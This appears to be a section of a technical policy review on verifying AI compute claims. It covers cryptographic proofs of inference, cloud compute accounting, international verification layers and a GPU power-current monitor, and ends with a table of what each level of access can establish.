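A cryptographic proof lets a provider show that an output came from a certain model without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks for such proofs. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and intermediate values, so the provider can't change them later. Sumcheck lets the verifier check a huge sum, such as those in matrix multiplication, by asking a few random questions. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For functions such as softmax, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in an approved lookup table.

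Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a random selection of layers. One inference with Llama 2 70B still took about 13.9 hours, including 13.5 hours to compute the answer in integer arithmetic. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without access to the model's weights.

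Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of a better chip. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 15 to 24 seconds. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the model's weights, but a provider of a closed model would need them hidden.

Hardly any of these measurements involve long contexts. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that proving took about 1.8 times as long when the input grew from 4 to 32 tokens, but attention takes almost no compute at these lengths. *Sable* notes that FlashProve, another fast system, worked with 1,024 tokens.

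Song estimates that a straightforward proof for Qwen3-0.6B at 32,768 tokens would take about 190 terabytes of memory. A redesign should reduce the number of values in the proof by an estimated factor of about 600 or more. In Song's full test of the earlier version, proving a 152-token text took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as generating it. A later version with a smaller sample of checks took 450 seconds.

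Song's proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed model. It doesn't show which chip did the work or how often. Creating such a record afterwards would take at least as much compute as honest inference, so the proof is evidence of a minimum amount of work. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proof require about 6.6 times the resources. Song also excludes the skipped attention described above from the guarantee.

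Verification can take far less time if weaker guarantees are acceptable. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an inference of Llama 2 7B. The paper's own method takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the intermediate values and a fraction of a millisecond to open one of them. However, its guarantees are not purely cryptographic, and each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

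A provider might understate its compute as well as overstate it. A proof of a single output cannot rule out additional computation, so checking for understatement requires information about the chips.

### Compute accounting by cloud providers

Cloud companies already know how much hardware their customers use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records of that use and verify customers' reports to regulators. This "compute accounting" can be theoretical, using the same chip-hours formula as the European Commission, or empirical, using measurements such as executed instruction counts, memory traffic or power consumption.

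Outsiders can calculate the theoretical maximum compute from billing data alone, which a customer can hardly falsify. If a company rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, they can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so a higher reported figure for that rental must be wrong. A lower limit is much harder to establish because the bill is the same however fully the chips are used. A service that mostly decodes at long contexts might achieve 1% of the peak, while one that mostly processes new input might achieve 70%.

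Instruction counts can narrow this range, but Heim and colleagues treat them as an upper bound too, because some of the operations may not belong to the workload. Power is a less precise measure because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work.

A cloud company can try to tell inference from training by looking at how chips communicate and how steadily they work. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier recognized ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator, and that customers may disguise their work.

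The proposal also depends on the cloud company being independent of the model developer. Many leading AI companies run their own data centres or partner closely with cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to internal use, but the company would then be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need another check.

### Accounting for every chip

Verification is harder between states, which may cheat deliberately and with large resources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options, drawing on 18 expert interviews, and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work matches its description and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

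The review describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which either tap the network between chips or measure signals such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it wouldn't verify a figure for a small benchmark.

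Inspectors using external sensors would repeat samples of the declared work and check that all the declared work adds up to the total estimated from the sensor readings. Ordinary inefficiency complicates this check. In the coding sessions described earlier, the services prefilled 5.3 times as many tokens as they would have with a perfect cache. An inspector who counted each token once would account for only about a fifth of that prefill, and the rest would look like undeclared work. Logs of lost caches could explain the difference, but an operator could also invent cache losses to hide undeclared work.

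Baker and colleagues outline options for accounting with duplicated operations and for controlling the non-determinism of outputs. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance. For now, whistleblower programmes and interviews are the most readily available methods, and determined states could probably circumvent the technical layers unless considerably more research is done. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026.

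Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU and built a monitor by fitting a model to the pattern of permitted work, which was inference and idling. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which the operator switched between declared inference and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator ran hidden training during the initial recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault.

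The monitor produces alarms, not a FLOP count. It also treats inference as permitted, so there is no reason to expect it to flag the extra inference that a company would be hiding if it understated its figure.

### Confidentiality, cost and the choice of check

The least demanding useful check is a calculation from the architecture and the token logs. It reveals technical secrets to the authority but nothing that users wrote. Rerunning the computation gives better evidence about the output, but the verifier has to see prompts and answers or use machines that keep them secret. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications and notes that the legal basis for such monitoring is unsettled. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that neither has to hand its data to the other.

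A figure for a fixed benchmark, such as the one on the EU's form, is much easier to verify than a service's total. An authority could have the provider repeat the task while an inspector watches the operation counters, and then compare the count with the formula. This requires neither access to users' data nor a proof for every answer. The inspector would still have to confirm that the model and software are the ones the provider normally uses. Attestation or a comparison with sampled outputs would help with this.

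The most practical way to check a whole service is to compare the total calculated from its logs with the limit set by chip-hours. If the company with the 1,000 rented chips reported 2 × 10²³ FLOPs for the month, that would be 8% of the chips' peak. Long contexts could easily produce a figure that low, but so could leaving some of the work out of the logs. An inspector could tell the two apart with operation counters, provided that the counters can be trusted and cover every chip.

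The table lists what each kind of access can establish for each measure.

| Measure | Public interface | Published weights | Confidential documents and logs | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum context window | Longest accepted input, unless the service drops text | Design limit | Design limit and service settings | Limit in the running software |
| Effective context length | Yes, for a stated test and pass mark | Yes, without the service's own limits | Provider's test results | Nothing further |
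| Mean attention span | No | Yes, for any position | Yes, if the documents describe every layer | Whether the software follows the design |
| FLOPs per token | No; timing gives at most a rough ratio | Yes, as designed | Yes, as designed | As executed |
| Memory for one request | No | Yes, as designed | Yes, with the rules for deleting entries | As measured |
| FLOPs of a whole service | No | No, because the workload is missing | Yes, if the logs are complete and honest | Upper limit from chip-hours, closer count from counters |
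| Absence of undeclared work | No | No | No | Partly, if the inspector can account for every chip |
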